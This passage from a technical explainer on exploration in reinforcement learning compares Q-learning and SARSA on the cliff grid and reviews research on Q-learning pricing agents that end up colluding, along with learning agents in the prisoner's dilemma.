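The first rule is Q-learning, whose update appears in the first section. The second is SARSA, which dates from 1994:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Both rules move the old estimate towards a target, which is the reward r plus a discounted estimate of future reward. They differ only in how they estimate that future reward. Q-learning uses max_b Q(s′,b), the highest estimate for any action in the new state s′, whatever the agent does there. SARSA (short for state, action, reward, state, action) uses Q(s′,a′), the estimate for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next, even if it picked that action at random. SARSA is therefore on-policy, while Q-learning is off-policy because it learns the value of greedy behaviour even when the agent behaves differently.

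Suppose the agent steps right along the edge into a cell that is six moves from the goal, and its estimates are already correct for an agent that never explores. In the new cell, moving right is worth −6, moving up or left is worth −8, and moving down is worth −113 (the fall, then 13 moves from the start). Q-learning's target for the step just taken is −1 − 6 = −7. SARSA's target is also −7 if the agent continues right, but −114 if it randomly steps down. With α = 0.1, that single fall lowers SARSA's estimate for the earlier, harmless step from −7 to −17.7, whereas Q-learning counts the fall only toward the value of stepping down. At ε = 0.1, SARSA's target averages about −9.8.

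Sutton and Barto ran both rules with ε fixed at 0.1. The Q-learning agent learned the values of the edge route but occasionally fell off the cliff because it still made random moves. The SARSA agent learned a longer, safer route through the upper part of the grid and collected more reward during training. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, add that walking the edge while exploring also hurts learning, since the falls make it harder for the agent to get the experience it needs.

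### Where the preference flips

The exploration rate at which the on-policy ranking changes is easy to estimate. On the edge route the agent passes ten cells directly above the cliff. In each one it explores with probability ε, and one exploratory move in four is a step down, so its chance of falling is ε/4 per cell. Counting a fall as a loss of 100, the expected loss from falls is

10 × (ε/4) × 100 = 250 ε

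Walking one row higher takes two extra moves. The two routes are equally good when 250 ε = 2, or ε = 0.8%. Below that rate the edge route is better even for an agent that explores, and above it the higher route is better.

This estimate ignores the progress lost in a fall. Including it raises the average loss per fall to about 107 and lowers the threshold to about 0.75%. The estimate also assumes that the agent never falls from the higher route, that it passes each cell once, and that other random moves reduce the return equally on both routes. The start cell also borders the cliff, but every route begins there. None of these corrections moves the threshold far from 1%.

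At Sutton and Barto's exploration rate of 0.1, the agent is well past the threshold. It has about a 22% chance of falling each time it walks the edge, and the expected loss is about 25, compared with 2 for the detour. One row up, it would have to slip down on two consecutive steps to fall, which happens on roughly 0.6% of trips.

The threshold depends on how much reward a mistake loses compared with the detour. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states and a discount factor of 0.9. Without exploration, the better action is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9. When half of all actions are exploratory, the order narrowly reverses, with the first worth 58.6 and the second 58.8. In the cliff example, the order reverses at an exploration rate about sixty times lower because one wrong step loses so much reward.

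### What each rule converges to

The GLIE conditions for convergence, introduced in the first section, apply differently to the two rules. Q-learning with a table needs only the first condition, that the agent keeps trying every action, and step sizes that shrink suitably. The agent's behaviour affects which entries it updates, but not how the target is calculated. A Q-learning agent can therefore explore at random forever and still learn the values of the edge route.

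SARSA also needs the second GLIE condition, that behaviour becomes greedy in the limit. Singh and colleagues prove that SARSA then reaches the same optimal values as Q-learning. They also prove that if exploration continues at a fixed rate, SARSA converges to the best policy available to an agent that will always explore that much. They point out that this second result is odd because the step sizes must still shrink to zero, so the agent keeps exploring long after it can no longer learn from what it finds.

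Their proof for lasting exploration covers rules that depend only on how the actions rank, as plain epsilon-greedy does. An exploration weight attached to one particular action falls outside it. Shani and colleagues provide a definition that does cover weights. They look for the policy π that earns the most when the agent actually follows the mixture

(1 − ε) π + ε π₀

where π₀ can be any fixed rule for exploring, including a weighted lottery. They show that this is equivalent to solving an ordinary problem in an altered world, where each action the agent chooses has a probability ε of giving way to one drawn from π₀. An on-policy learner is in effect solving that altered problem, and changing the weights changes the problem.

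If the step down on the cliff grid has a weight of 3 and the other three moves each have a weight of 1, half of all exploratory moves are steps down, and the threshold falls from 0.8% to 0.4%. If the step down has a weight of 1/3 instead, one exploratory move in ten is a step down, and the threshold rises to 2%. A SARSA agent with ε fixed at 1% would settle on the higher route in the first case and on the edge in the second, although the rewards are identical.

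For a tabular Q-learning agent, the same weights change how fast it learns but not the values it converges to, as long as every weight is positive. A weight of 3 on one of four moves cuts each other move's share of exploratory picks from a quarter to a sixth, so the agent needs about 1.5 times as many exploratory moves to try those moves as often as it would with equal weights. The values it converges to stay the same only if the task stays fixed. The task changes when another player is learning at the same time, as in the prisoner's dilemma discussed later.

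### Why real runs can fall short of the guarantee

SARSA's detour should be temporary if ε falls to zero slowly enough, but it can easily last through a run of ordinary length. For an agent that explores, the edge becomes the best route only once ε drops below 0.8%, which happens at about step 12,000 under the schedule ε = exp(−0.0004 t) from the first section. The agent will make only about 20 exploratory moves after that, scattered over the whole grid, and its estimates for the edge still reflect the falls it took when ε was high, so it will probably keep to the higher route.

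Step size matters too, because many people keep α constant instead of shrinking it. Georgiev and colleagues tried constant step sizes between 0.5 and 0.99 in grids where a simulated robot's moves went astray 1% of the time. On the two problems they report in detail, no run learned the correct value of every position, even with entirely random exploration. Raising the number of episodes to 10,000 did not help. On a simpler grid with much less reliable moves, they got all the values to converge, but only by shrinking the step size as visits accumulated.

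Sutton and Barto describe a related error that comes from the "max" in the Q-learning rule. Their agent can end the episode at once for a reward of 0 or enter a branch whose payoffs average −0.1 but vary widely. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the agent overvalues the branch at first. With ε and α held at 0.1, it still enters the branch about 5% more often than it should, however long it trains. Keeping two sets of estimates, one to select the best action and the other to value it, removes nearly all of this error.

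The larger gap between theory and practice comes from function approximation, where a neural network or similar model replaces the table. Updating one estimate then changes others, so exploration weights can alter the final answer even for an off-policy learner. For example, suppose a model can't distinguish option A from option B and must give both the same value. A pays 1, B pays 0, and a third option, C, pays 0.6. If the agent always explores and samples evenly, the shared estimate for A and B settles at 0.5 and C looks best. If A's exploration weight is three times B's, the shared estimate settles at 0.75 and C looks worse, and more training doesn't correct this ranking.

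Singh and colleagues' proofs that SARSA converges apply only when its value estimates are stored in a table. If SARSA instead computes each estimate as a weighted sum of features, the estimates stay bounded but may not converge.

Experiments with neural networks add some noisy evidence that the schedule matters. Perkins, Escobar and Green (2025), in *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay*, trained a network to balance a pole on a moving cart, multiplying ε by a fixed factor at each iteration. When ε fell too fast, the agent learned only early in the run and got stuck with a suboptimal policy. A factor of 0.9999 did best. A schedule with inverse decay gave the highest average reward when the agent replayed its stored experiences evenly, but did very badly when the agent favoured those with the largest errors. Results differed so much between runs that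 the ranking of schedules is uncertain, but a good value of ε evidently depends on the other training settings.

### Speed against final accuracy

A recent theoretical analysis puts the choice of ε in terms of a trade-off. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, study Q-learning agents whose behaviour changes as their estimates do. With probability ε the agent picks at random, and otherwise it follows the Boltzmann rule with temperature τ. Their bound on the squared gap between the agent's actual performance and the best possible has two parts. One comes from errors in the estimates and shrinks with training, but more slowly when ε is small. The other never shrinks, and it contains the term

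12 ε² / (1 − γ)⁴

The second part is there because the agent continues to act at random some of the time, however good its estimates are.

They tested this on a ring of 20 states with ten actions in each. One action moves the agent to the next state and gives a reward of 1, and the other nine leave it where it is and give 0. They started the agent with estimates that wrongly favoured staying put, then compared ε at 0.01, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.1, with τ fixed at 0.1. With smaller ε, performance improved more slowly but ended closer to the optimum. With no exploration (ε and τ both zero), the agent did not converge.

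At ε = 0.01, the agent at first tries the useful action only about once in 1,000 steps, compared with once in 100 at ε = 0.1. Once the estimates are right, though, nine in ten exploratory picks waste a step. With γ = 0.99, the agent then earns about 91 of a possible 100 at ε = 0.1 and about 99 at ε = 0.01. The bound is far looser than these figures, since the term above allows a permanent gap of about 3,500 at ε = 0.1. It is therefore a guide to the direction of the trade-off but not much use for estimating its size. The experiment also used a separate fixed ε for each run, so it does not show how well a single decaying schedule would combine the advantages of high and low values.

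An older comparison did include decaying schedules. In *TempoRL*, Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues (2021) trained Q-learning agents for 10,000 episodes on three 6-by-10 grids, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling off a cliff. The scores below measure the area under the reward curve, and a score near 1 means the agent quickly learned to reach the goal.

| Schedule for ε | Cliff | Bridge | Zigzag |
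|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, from 1 to 0 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Logarithmic, from 1 to 0.00001 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Constant at 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Biedenkapp and colleagues conclude that the linear schedule explored too much and the logarithmic one too little. The linear schedule's ε averages 0.5 over the run, five times the constant rate. The constant schedule succeeded here, whereas Bailey and Guy found that their simulated swimmer improved only when ε decayed.

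The schedule mattered much less for agents that used Biedenkapp and colleagues' own method, in which the agent chooses both an action and how many times to repeat it. On the bridge grid with the linear schedule, this method raised the score from 0.75 to 0.97. The penalty for a poor schedule therefore depends partly on how far the agent can move on a single decision.

These scores reflect how soon the agents learned, not which route they ended up preferring. The penalty for a fall on these grids was also much smaller than in Sutton and Barto's version, and there was no penalty for each step, so the comparison does not test the change in best policy calculated above.

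### When the safer route is the right one

Whether SARSA's detour is a mistake depends on whether the agent keeps exploring after training. If it stops, the detour one row up scores −15, while the route along the edge scores −13. If it keeps exploring at ε = 0.1, the detour scores more than 20 points higher on average, so the Q-learning agent has learned the wrong route for its own behaviour. A test with exploration switched off would show only the detour's 2-point disadvantage.

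Shani and colleagues prove that when an agent follows the policy that is best at one exploration rate, lowering the rate never makes its performance worse. An agent that learned a cautious policy can therefore explore less after training without losing performance, although the policy may still fall short of the optimum. The result does not hold for every kind of exploration. In tasks where actions are continuous quantities, such as the force of a motor, agents often explore by adding random noise to the chosen action, and in some cases reducing that noise makes a policy learned under it perform worse.

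Their analysis also suggests varying the exploration rate by state. With a fixed ε, the upper bound on the return lost relative to optimal behaviour is proportional to ε and to the average loss from a single random move in the worst state. On the cliff grid, one random move reduces the return by about 29 on average in the last cell of the edge, and by about 1 in a cell one row up. If ε varies by state, the bound depends on the largest product of a state's ε and its average loss from a random move. An agent that explores freely in the open and very little beside the cliff could therefore keep most of its exploration and still learn, on-policy, to take the short route.

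## Two pricing agents: how the method of exploration changes the prices they learn

When two agents learn side by side, each one's exploration changes the task the other is learning, unlike on the cliff grid, where the cliff stayed in the same place whatever the agent did. Economists have studied this most closely in simulated markets, where each agent sets prices for one of two competing sellers and both often end up charging more than the competitive price.

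An agent may keep its price high because it stopped trying lower prices before it learned how profitable they were, like the locked-in agents described earlier. Or it may have learned that the other agent responds to a price cut by cutting its own price. The agents' method of exploration affects which of these happens, but researchers disagree about how.

### The simulated market

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses two Q-learning agents to set prices for two firms with similar products. In each period, both agents set a price at the same time, then each sees both prices and its own profit. A unit costs 1 to make. Some buyers will pay a little more for the product they prefer, so the cheaper firm does not win the whole market.

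The two benchmarks are the competitive price, at which neither firm could raise its current profit by changing only its own price, and the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' combined profit. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reanalyse this market and put the competitive price at 1.47, with a profit of 0.223 per firm, and the monopoly price at 1.93, with a profit of 0.338. Firms that both charge 1.93 each earn 51% more than at the competitive price, but either could earn even more for one period by undercutting the other. The agents choose from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

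An agent without memory keeps only 15 estimates, one for each price. It can't respond to what its rival just did, so it can't punish a price cut. With one-period memory, the state is the pair of prices that the two firms charged last time. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 states and 3,375 estimates, and the agent can learn to charge a high price after a period of high prices and a low one after its rival has undercut it. The threat of a low price only deters an agent that gives weight to later profits, so the discount factor γ also matters. Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by such rewards and punishments.

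### High profits across the whole grid of settings

The agents in the 2020 experiment used epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = exp(−βt), where β is the decay rate. Each price's estimate started at its average earnings against a rival that priced at random, and the discount factor γ was 0.95. Calvano and colleagues tried 100 step sizes α between 0.025 and 0.25 and 100 decay rates up to 2 × 10⁻⁵, with 1,000 runs for each combination. They stopped a run once neither agent's greedy choice in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Runs took about 400,000 periods with the fastest decay and several million with the slowest.

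They scored each run by its profit gain:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The average gain was between 70% and 90% everywhere on the grid. It tended to be highest when α and β were both low, although lowering either too far reduced it. At the settings examined most closely, α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the average gain was 85%.

These agents might have failed to find better prices, so Calvano and colleagues reran the experiment in conditions where collusion makes no sense. When they lowered γ to 0.35, the gain dropped to 16%. It rose a little as γ fell further, which they attribute to γ's side effect on the speed of learning. Agents without memory had a gain of 18.5%, according to the online appendix. Much of the remaining gain comes from the price grid, which doesn't include the exact competitive price and can by itself add about 12 points.

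They also calculated the best reply to each agent's final strategy. In about half of the runs, both agents were playing their best replies over the sequence of prices they actually charged. On average, an agent lost only 0.2% by not playing its best reply.

The appendix includes a version with Boltzmann exploration, in which the temperature fell over time. The profit gain was almost the same, at 86%, and learning took under 400,000 periods instead of more than 1.5 million. But the agents learned rather different strategies. Both were playing best replies in only 9% of runs, and undercutting was profitable in more than 15%.

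### Forcing a price cut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited until learning had finished and then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. They chose the cut that would earn that agent the most in that period. Both agents then went back to following their learned strategies. The researchers repeated the test with cuts of other sizes.

When both agents settled on the same price, that price was most often 1.78. When one agent was then forced to cut its price from this level, the other lowered its own by about 13% in the next period, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first agent's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average and raised it in only a small share of cases.

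After a small forced price cut, both agents went below the forced price before returning to the old one. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as punishment but would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to a resting point. Across the grid, the response was harsher where profits were higher, with a correlation of 0.76.

The agents had adapted closely to each other. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners and switched off exploration, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

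### Random exploration against optimistic starting values

Other researchers had found high prices among agents that had no memory or gave no weight to the future, so punishment could not explain those prices. Many of these agents explored through optimistic initialisation. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with epsilon-greedy exploration in one market.

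The products are identical, so all buyers go to the cheaper firm. Each unit costs a firm 1, and buyers will pay up to 2, so the monopoly price is 2. Two of the 15 possible prices are below cost. The lowest price above cost is about 1.07, which is the competitive outcome on this grid. The agents that explored at random had neutral starting estimates and a step size of 0.3. The optimistic agents explored only because their starting estimates were high. Each setting had 1,000 runs.

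Without memory, the agents that explored at random almost always settled at a price of 1.07, and never more than one step above it. With 100 possible prices instead of 15, they settled almost exactly at cost. The optimistic agents settled well above cost. Agents that combined the two methods settled in between, and their prices were closer to cost the more they explored at random.

Optimistic agents can get stuck at a price even when undercutting would earn more. Suppose both charge 1.93 and split the market, so each earns about 0.46. An agent that undercut to 1.84 would win the whole market and earn 0.84. But suppose its estimate for 1.84 started at 3, and it tried that price six times while its rival was charging less. It earned nothing each time, so with α = 0.3 the estimate fell to 3 × 0.7⁶ = 0.35. Because that is below 0.46, a greedy agent won't try 1.84 again. A single random try while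 the rival is at 1.93 would raise the estimate to 0.50 and make undercutting the greedy choice.

The estimate was a fair summary of those six tries, but it became out of date when the rival changed its price. Sutton and Barto warn against optimistic initialisation in changing environments for this reason. (A further mechanism, in which two agents' errors become linked and keep them cycling between high and low prices, belongs to the theory of coupled learners in the next section.)

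The pattern was the same when the agents had one-period memory and γ was close to 0. Optimistic agents charged high prices even though they gave almost no weight to future punishment, and agents that explored at random priced competitively. As γ rose, the randomly exploring agents charged more, and at high γ they earned more than 80% of monopoly profit.

Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine when agents keep prices high because a cut would bring retaliation, and spurious when they have missed a chance to earn more. An agent in spurious collusion could therefore earn more at another price, given what its rival charges. In genuine collusion, no lower price would earn it more in the long run, though buyers pay too much in both cases. The forced price-cut test distinguished the two. After exploring at random, patient agents with memory punished price cuts, while optimistic agents without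 memory, or with γ near 0, did not.

Optimistic initialisation can also produce genuine collusion. In the 2020 appendix, agents with memory and γ = 0.95 started with every estimate at 10, about twice the usual value, and never explored at random. Their profit gain was 98%, and undercutting was unprofitable in 95% of runs. The high starting values had led them to try every price in every state, and their memory allowed them to punish undercutting.

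### How many tries each price gets

The decay rate printed in the 2023 paper is β = 4 × 10⁻⁴, the same as in the first section's running example, so an agent without memory gets about 167 exploratory tries of each price, which is plenty. An agent with memory spreads the same 2,500 exploratory tries over 3,375 combinations of state and price, so each combination gets less than one try on average.

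In their 2020 paper, Calvano and colleagues use a stricter count, which includes a try only if the agent picked its price at random and both firms had also done so in the previous period.

| Decay rate β | Exploratory picks | Per price, no memory | Per state and price, with memory | Stricter count, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ (printed in 2023) | 2,500 | 167 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ (fastest in the 2020 grid) | 50,000 | 3,333 | 15 | 4 |
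| 4 × 10⁻⁶ (main 2020 experiment) | 250,000 | 16,667 | 74 | about 20 |

The printed rate is 20 times the fastest decay in the 2020 grid and 100 times the rate in the main experiment. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues said that four tries, by the stricter count, were barely enough for decent learning. With 0.2 tries, most estimates would stay close to their starting values, and it is hard to see how agents could learn to punish price cuts consistently.

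The 2023 paper gives only this rate, 4 × 10⁻⁴, for agents with and without memory. The agents with memory probably explored for much longer, either because the rate is a misprint for 4 × 10⁻⁶ or because it applies only to the runs without memory. The 2020 appendix supports this reading, since agents with memory that sold identical products and explored at the slower rate had a profit gain of 77%, close to the 2023 result. The uncertainty does not affect the comparison between the two methods without memory, because agents try each price plenty of times at either rate.

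### Is the update rule or the exploration to blame?

*Artificial Intelligence and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2021) focuses on how agents update their estimates. Ordinary Q-learning is asynchronous, meaning the agent updates only its estimate for the price it charged. A synchronous agent also works out what every other price would have earned in the same period and updates all its estimates. When agents gave no weight to future profits, synchronous updating led to competitive prices, while asynchronous updating could lead to prices close to the monopoly level.

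In the example above, a synchronous agent would calculate that a price of 1.84 would have earned 0.84 and would correct its estimate without ever charging that price. To do this, it needs extra information about how demand responds to prices. A middle way is to build simple economic reasoning into asynchronous agents. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), by the same three economists, reports that this changes the agents' prices considerably.

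This account and the 2023 comparison are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Asker and colleagues' asynchronous agents started with optimistic estimates, and their prices fell when random exploration was added. Better updating and more random exploration both give an agent the information it was missing about how much it would earn by undercutting now.

The disagreement is sharper with those who think poor exploration also explains the high prices of agents with memory. Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated agents that use batteries to trade electricity. The agents quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive, and Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration could be the cause. They also found that a regulator could push the market towards better outcomes by intervening while the agents learned.

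*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) then tested the remedy directly and found that more thorough exploration made Q-learning agents that had seemed collusive play more competitively. Some more sophisticated algorithms could also exploit the seemingly collusive agents, which should be difficult if those agents punish undercutting effectively. Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, saw very little room for even a very clever opponent to exploit their own trained agents, because an agent could gain only 0.2% on average by switching to the best reply. But they measured this after learning had ended and left open whether an opponent could exploit the agents while they were still learning.

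*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also finds that Q-learning agents in a simplified market learn to punish price changes, and that the most successful ones follow a rule known as win-stay, lose-shift.

Two agents can also keep prices high because they explore in the same way. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) tested several bandit algorithms that do not condition on past prices. Epsilon-greedy agents and Thompson sampling agents reached competitive prices, but two UCB agents with the same settings kept prices high. UCB makes no random choices, so two identical agents can end up trying the same prices at the same time. Each then learns that it earns more when both charge a high price than when both charge a low one, but gathers little evidence about what it would earn by undercutting the other. Prices quickly became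 competitive when the two agents used different algorithms, and the effect also shrank considerably with more than three sellers.

### Slower decay can produce more genuine collusion

Den Boer and colleagues reduced the market to two prices, the competitive price and the monopoly price. An agent with one-period memory then has only four states and 16 strategies, so they could check every pair of strategies and find the pairs in which each strategy is the best reply to the other.

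There are at most three such pairs. In the first, both agents always charge the low price. In the second, both play "grim trigger", charging the high price until someone undercuts and the low price from then on. In the third, both play "win-stay, lose-shift", charging the high price if their last prices matched and the low price otherwise. Den Boer and colleagues count the second and third pairs as collusive because both strategies punish undercutting.

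These collusive pairs exist only when exploration is rare enough, because an agent gains little from cooperating with a rival that often prices at random. With γ = 0.95, grim trigger requires ε below about 0.52, and win-stay, lose-shift requires ε below about 0.29. Early in training, the agents therefore cannot settle into either pattern, however much data they have. Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of five decay rates.

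| Decay rate β | Exploratory picks | Step at which win-stay, lose-shift becomes possible | Share of runs ending in a collusive pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 | 1,230,860 | 55% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 123,086 | 54% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 10⁻² | 100 | 123 | 1% |

Longer exploration gave the agents more chances to discover a collusive pair once one existed. This seems to contradict Abada and colleagues, for whom more exploration means more competition. Part of the explanation may be that "more exploration" can mean either a slower decline towards zero or a rate that stays high. A slowly declining rate eventually reaches the range where collusion is possible, but a high constant rate never does. Even a constant ε of 0.1, which is low enough for both collusive pairs, could lead to much less collusion than a declining rate. The table also counts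 only genuine collusion, so prices may still be high after fast decay because of spurious collusion.

Collusive strategies cannot account for all the high prices in these runs. In one set of simulations with β = 10⁻⁴, both agents charged the high price about 75% of the time, but only about 43% of runs ended in one of the collusive pairs of strategies. Another 53% ended in a pair of strategies that were not best replies to each other.

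### Objections to the price-cut test

Den Boer and colleagues also object to the forced price-cut test because strategies that are not collusive can pass it. In their example, both firms charge the high price until firm 1 is forced to cut. Firm 2 then cuts too, firm 1 stays low for one more period, and both return to the high price. Firm 1 loses overall whenever γ is above about 0.27. Firm 2's cut looks like punishment, but firm 1 never responds when firm 2 cuts first, so firm 2 could undercut in every period and earn 0.368 each time instead of 0.338.

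Forcing each firm to cut in turn would expose this case. The objection also has less force for the half of Calvano and colleagues' runs in which both agents were playing best replies. If undercutting would raise an agent's profit today but not undercutting is still its best reply, then the rival's response must cost the agent more profit later. Those runs had an average profit gain of 85%, so they are better evidence of genuine collusion than the average response to a price cut. In the other half, the agents' small losses suggest that they were playing close to best replies but don't establish why prices were high.

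Another objection is that learning to collude takes hundreds of thousands of periods, but with γ = 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1% of an agent's total discounted profit. During those 165 periods the agents choose prices almost entirely at random. They still earn 0.280 per period, more than the competitive profit, because most of the 15 prices lie above the competitive level. If the price grid is centred on the competitive price, random pricing earns 22% less than the competitive profit.

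Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that learning is slow and suggest that firms could train their agents in simulation first. In the experiment with new partners, the agents lost most of their coordination but regained it fairly quickly, which gives this idea limited support. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning agents can learn to collude, but too slowly to matter to the firms. It adds that both firms would have to start the same algorithm at the same time with the same settings, which would suggest an explicit agreement. It leaves open whether other algorithms could pose a real threat.

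### A price can lock in because nobody undercuts it

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that high prices can persist without any punishment. Their agents have one-period memory and use Boltzmann exploration until a fixed deadline, after which they always act greedily. Suppose that at the deadline every agent ranks the same high price first, both in the current state and in the state where everyone has just charged that price. Suppose also that in the second of these states the estimate for every other price satisfies

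Q(other price) ≤ (profit at the high price) / (1 − γ)

The right-hand side is the value of earning the high-price profit forever. All the agents then charge the high price in every later period. They never again update their estimates for other prices in that state, so an agent that underestimates the value of undercutting will not correct its estimate.

Chica and colleagues also show that agents can reach this point when all their estimates start at zero. In one possible sequence, every agent happens to charge the high price throughout the exploration phase. No agent undercuts, so the estimates for undercutting stay at zero while the estimate for the high price grows. The probability of this sequence is positive and is a lower bound on the chance of lock-in. With two firms and 15 prices, the bound is at most 1 in 50,625. It counts only one of many ways to get stuck, so it proves that lock-in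 can happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

The same proof works for the competitive price. If the agents happen to keep charging that price while they explore, they can lock in there, so the bias in this model has no fixed direction and the price they settle on depends on chance during exploration. Chica and colleagues classify this kind of lock-in as spurious. Their result also covers epsilon-greedy exploration that declines fast enough to stop, as in the 2020 experiment. But after long exploration the agents have tried undercutting many times, so a low estimate for it can reflect punishment they have experienced. The two explanations can therefore both be right for agents that have explored for different lengths of time.

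### Why field data cannot settle the question

Pricing software is common outside the laboratory. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. In their 2023 paper, they also cite studies of German petrol stations and Amazon sellers that found evidence that such software may raise prices. They note, however, that this kind of research usually cannot identify the mechanism.

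The explanations differ mainly in what an agent would do at prices that nobody charges. If two petrol stations keep their prices high, their price records look the same whether each station's software has learned that undercutting brings retaliation or has never learned that undercutting is profitable. A price cut followed by a rival's cut is also ambiguous, because both firms may be reacting to a change in costs or demand. Firms rarely disclose how their software works, so researchers do not know how it explored, what estimates it started with, or whether it updated one price at a time. It may not use Q-learning at all, and Bichler and colleagues say there is no evidence that this method is especially common in pricing.

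In a simulation, researchers can read every estimate, force a price cut and repeat the training with a different exploration schedule. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could do something similar by demanding a firm's pricing software and testing it in a simulated copy of its market.

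## Learning agents in a prisoner's dilemma: exploration rates, decay and added biases

Some of the pricing agents kept prices high even though they had no memory and so could not punish a price cut. The prisoner's dilemma reduces their situation to two players with two moves each, which makes it simple enough to prove results about.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, present the game as an investment. Alice and Bob each start with $2 and decide at the same time whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, which lies between 1 and 2, and they split it equally. Investing counts as cooperation and keeping the money as defection. Alice's payoffs are:

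| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2g | g |
| Alice defects | 2 + g | 2 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 2 + g by defecting and 2g by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 2 by defecting and g by cooperating. So she gets 2 − g more by defecting whatever Bob does, and the same holds for Bob with the roles reversed. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, although both would get more from mutual cooperation. With g = 1.8, each player gets 3.6 from mutual cooperation and 2 from mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 3.8 and the cooperator 1.8.

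Suppose Bob cooperates with probability p, whatever Alice does. Her average payoff is g + gp if she cooperates and 2 + gp if she defects. An exploration weight that makes Bob try cooperation more often raises both values equally and leaves defection ahead by 2 − g. Alice can learn to rate cooperation higher only if her moves tend to match Bob's.

### How matched moves sustain cooperation

Banchio and Mantegazza show how this happens with two epsilon-greedy Q-learning agents that have no memory of past moves. Each agent keeps one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting, and updates only the estimate for the move it just made.

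In an example with g = 1.8, a step size α of 0.05 and a discount factor γ of 0, the estimates track immediate payoffs. While both agents cooperate, their estimates for cooperation stay near 3.6. Alice occasionally defects by chance and receives 3.8. Eventually her estimate for defection exceeds her estimate for cooperation, and she begins to defect regularly. Bob now gets only 1.8 for cooperating, so his estimate for cooperation drops and he soon defects as well.

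Both agents then get 2 per round, and their estimates for defection fall quickly. One round of mutual defection lowers an estimate of 3.6 to 3.52. Their estimates for cooperation hardly change, because they rarely cooperate during this phase and so seldom receive the 1.8 that cooperating with a defector pays. Soon both agents have a higher estimate for cooperation than for defection, and the cycle starts again.

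Each agent is in effect comparing the payoff from mutual cooperation with the payoff from mutual defection. It gathers too little evidence about what happens when only one of them changes its move. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the two agents' estimates "spontaneous coupling". Each agent makes an error, since it would earn 2 − g more by defecting for as long as its partner kept cooperating. But the shared error leaves both better off than mutual defection. (For sellers, cooperating means charging a high price.)

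The cycle depends on rare exploration. According to Banchio and Mantegazza's Proposition 1, cooperation can last only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

| Growth factor g | Gain from defecting | Cooperation can last if ε is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 18% |
| 1.4 | 0.6 | 35% |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 67% |

Above the threshold, each agent tries both moves often enough to learn that defection earns a higher reward, and both end up preferring it. One sentence in the paper's discussion reverses this, but the proposition and its algebra show that cooperation occurs below the threshold. Studies of Q-learning in games usually set ε at 10% or less, well inside the cooperative range for most values of g. With g = 1.8, the paper's formula implies that the agents prefer cooperation about 99% of the time at ε = 0.1 and about 90% at ε = 0.5.

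Some starting estimates lead to permanent mutual defection even below the threshold. The proof also assumes that both agents start with identical estimates and that the step size is vanishingly small, so that learning is smooth and without random jumps. When the agents start with different estimates, the equations behave chaotically, although Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations still cycle around a similar average.

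Synchronous updating breaks the link. After a round of mutual defection at g = 1.8, a synchronous agent would move its estimate for cooperation towards 1.8 and its estimate for defection towards 2. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that agents learning about every move at the same pace end up choosing the better reply, which explains why Asker and colleagues' synchronous pricing agents competed.

In *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, Compte (2023) simulated a similar game with random payoffs and found more evidence that timing matters. In each round, a random shock changed the agents' payoffs, and this shock was either the same for both agents or separate for each. With ε = 0.05, both agents cooperated in 48% of rounds when shocks were shared and in 5% when they were separate. A run of bad luck during mutual defection can make cooperation look better, but this helps only if both agents have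 the bad luck at the same time.

### Does the cooperation last?

Banchio and Mantegazza's theory implies that lowering ε should favour cooperation. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, found the opposite over part of the payoff range. They kept α at 0.05 and γ at 0.99 and lowered ε from 0.1 to 0.00001. For values of g up to 1.6, the agents then preferred cooperation less of the time. Cooperation emerged only once g reached about 1.6, whereas the theory predicts it from just above 1. A shortage of exploratory data cannot explain the drop, because the runs with rare exploration lasted a billion rounds instead of 100,000, so each agent made about 10,000 exploratory choices in both cases.

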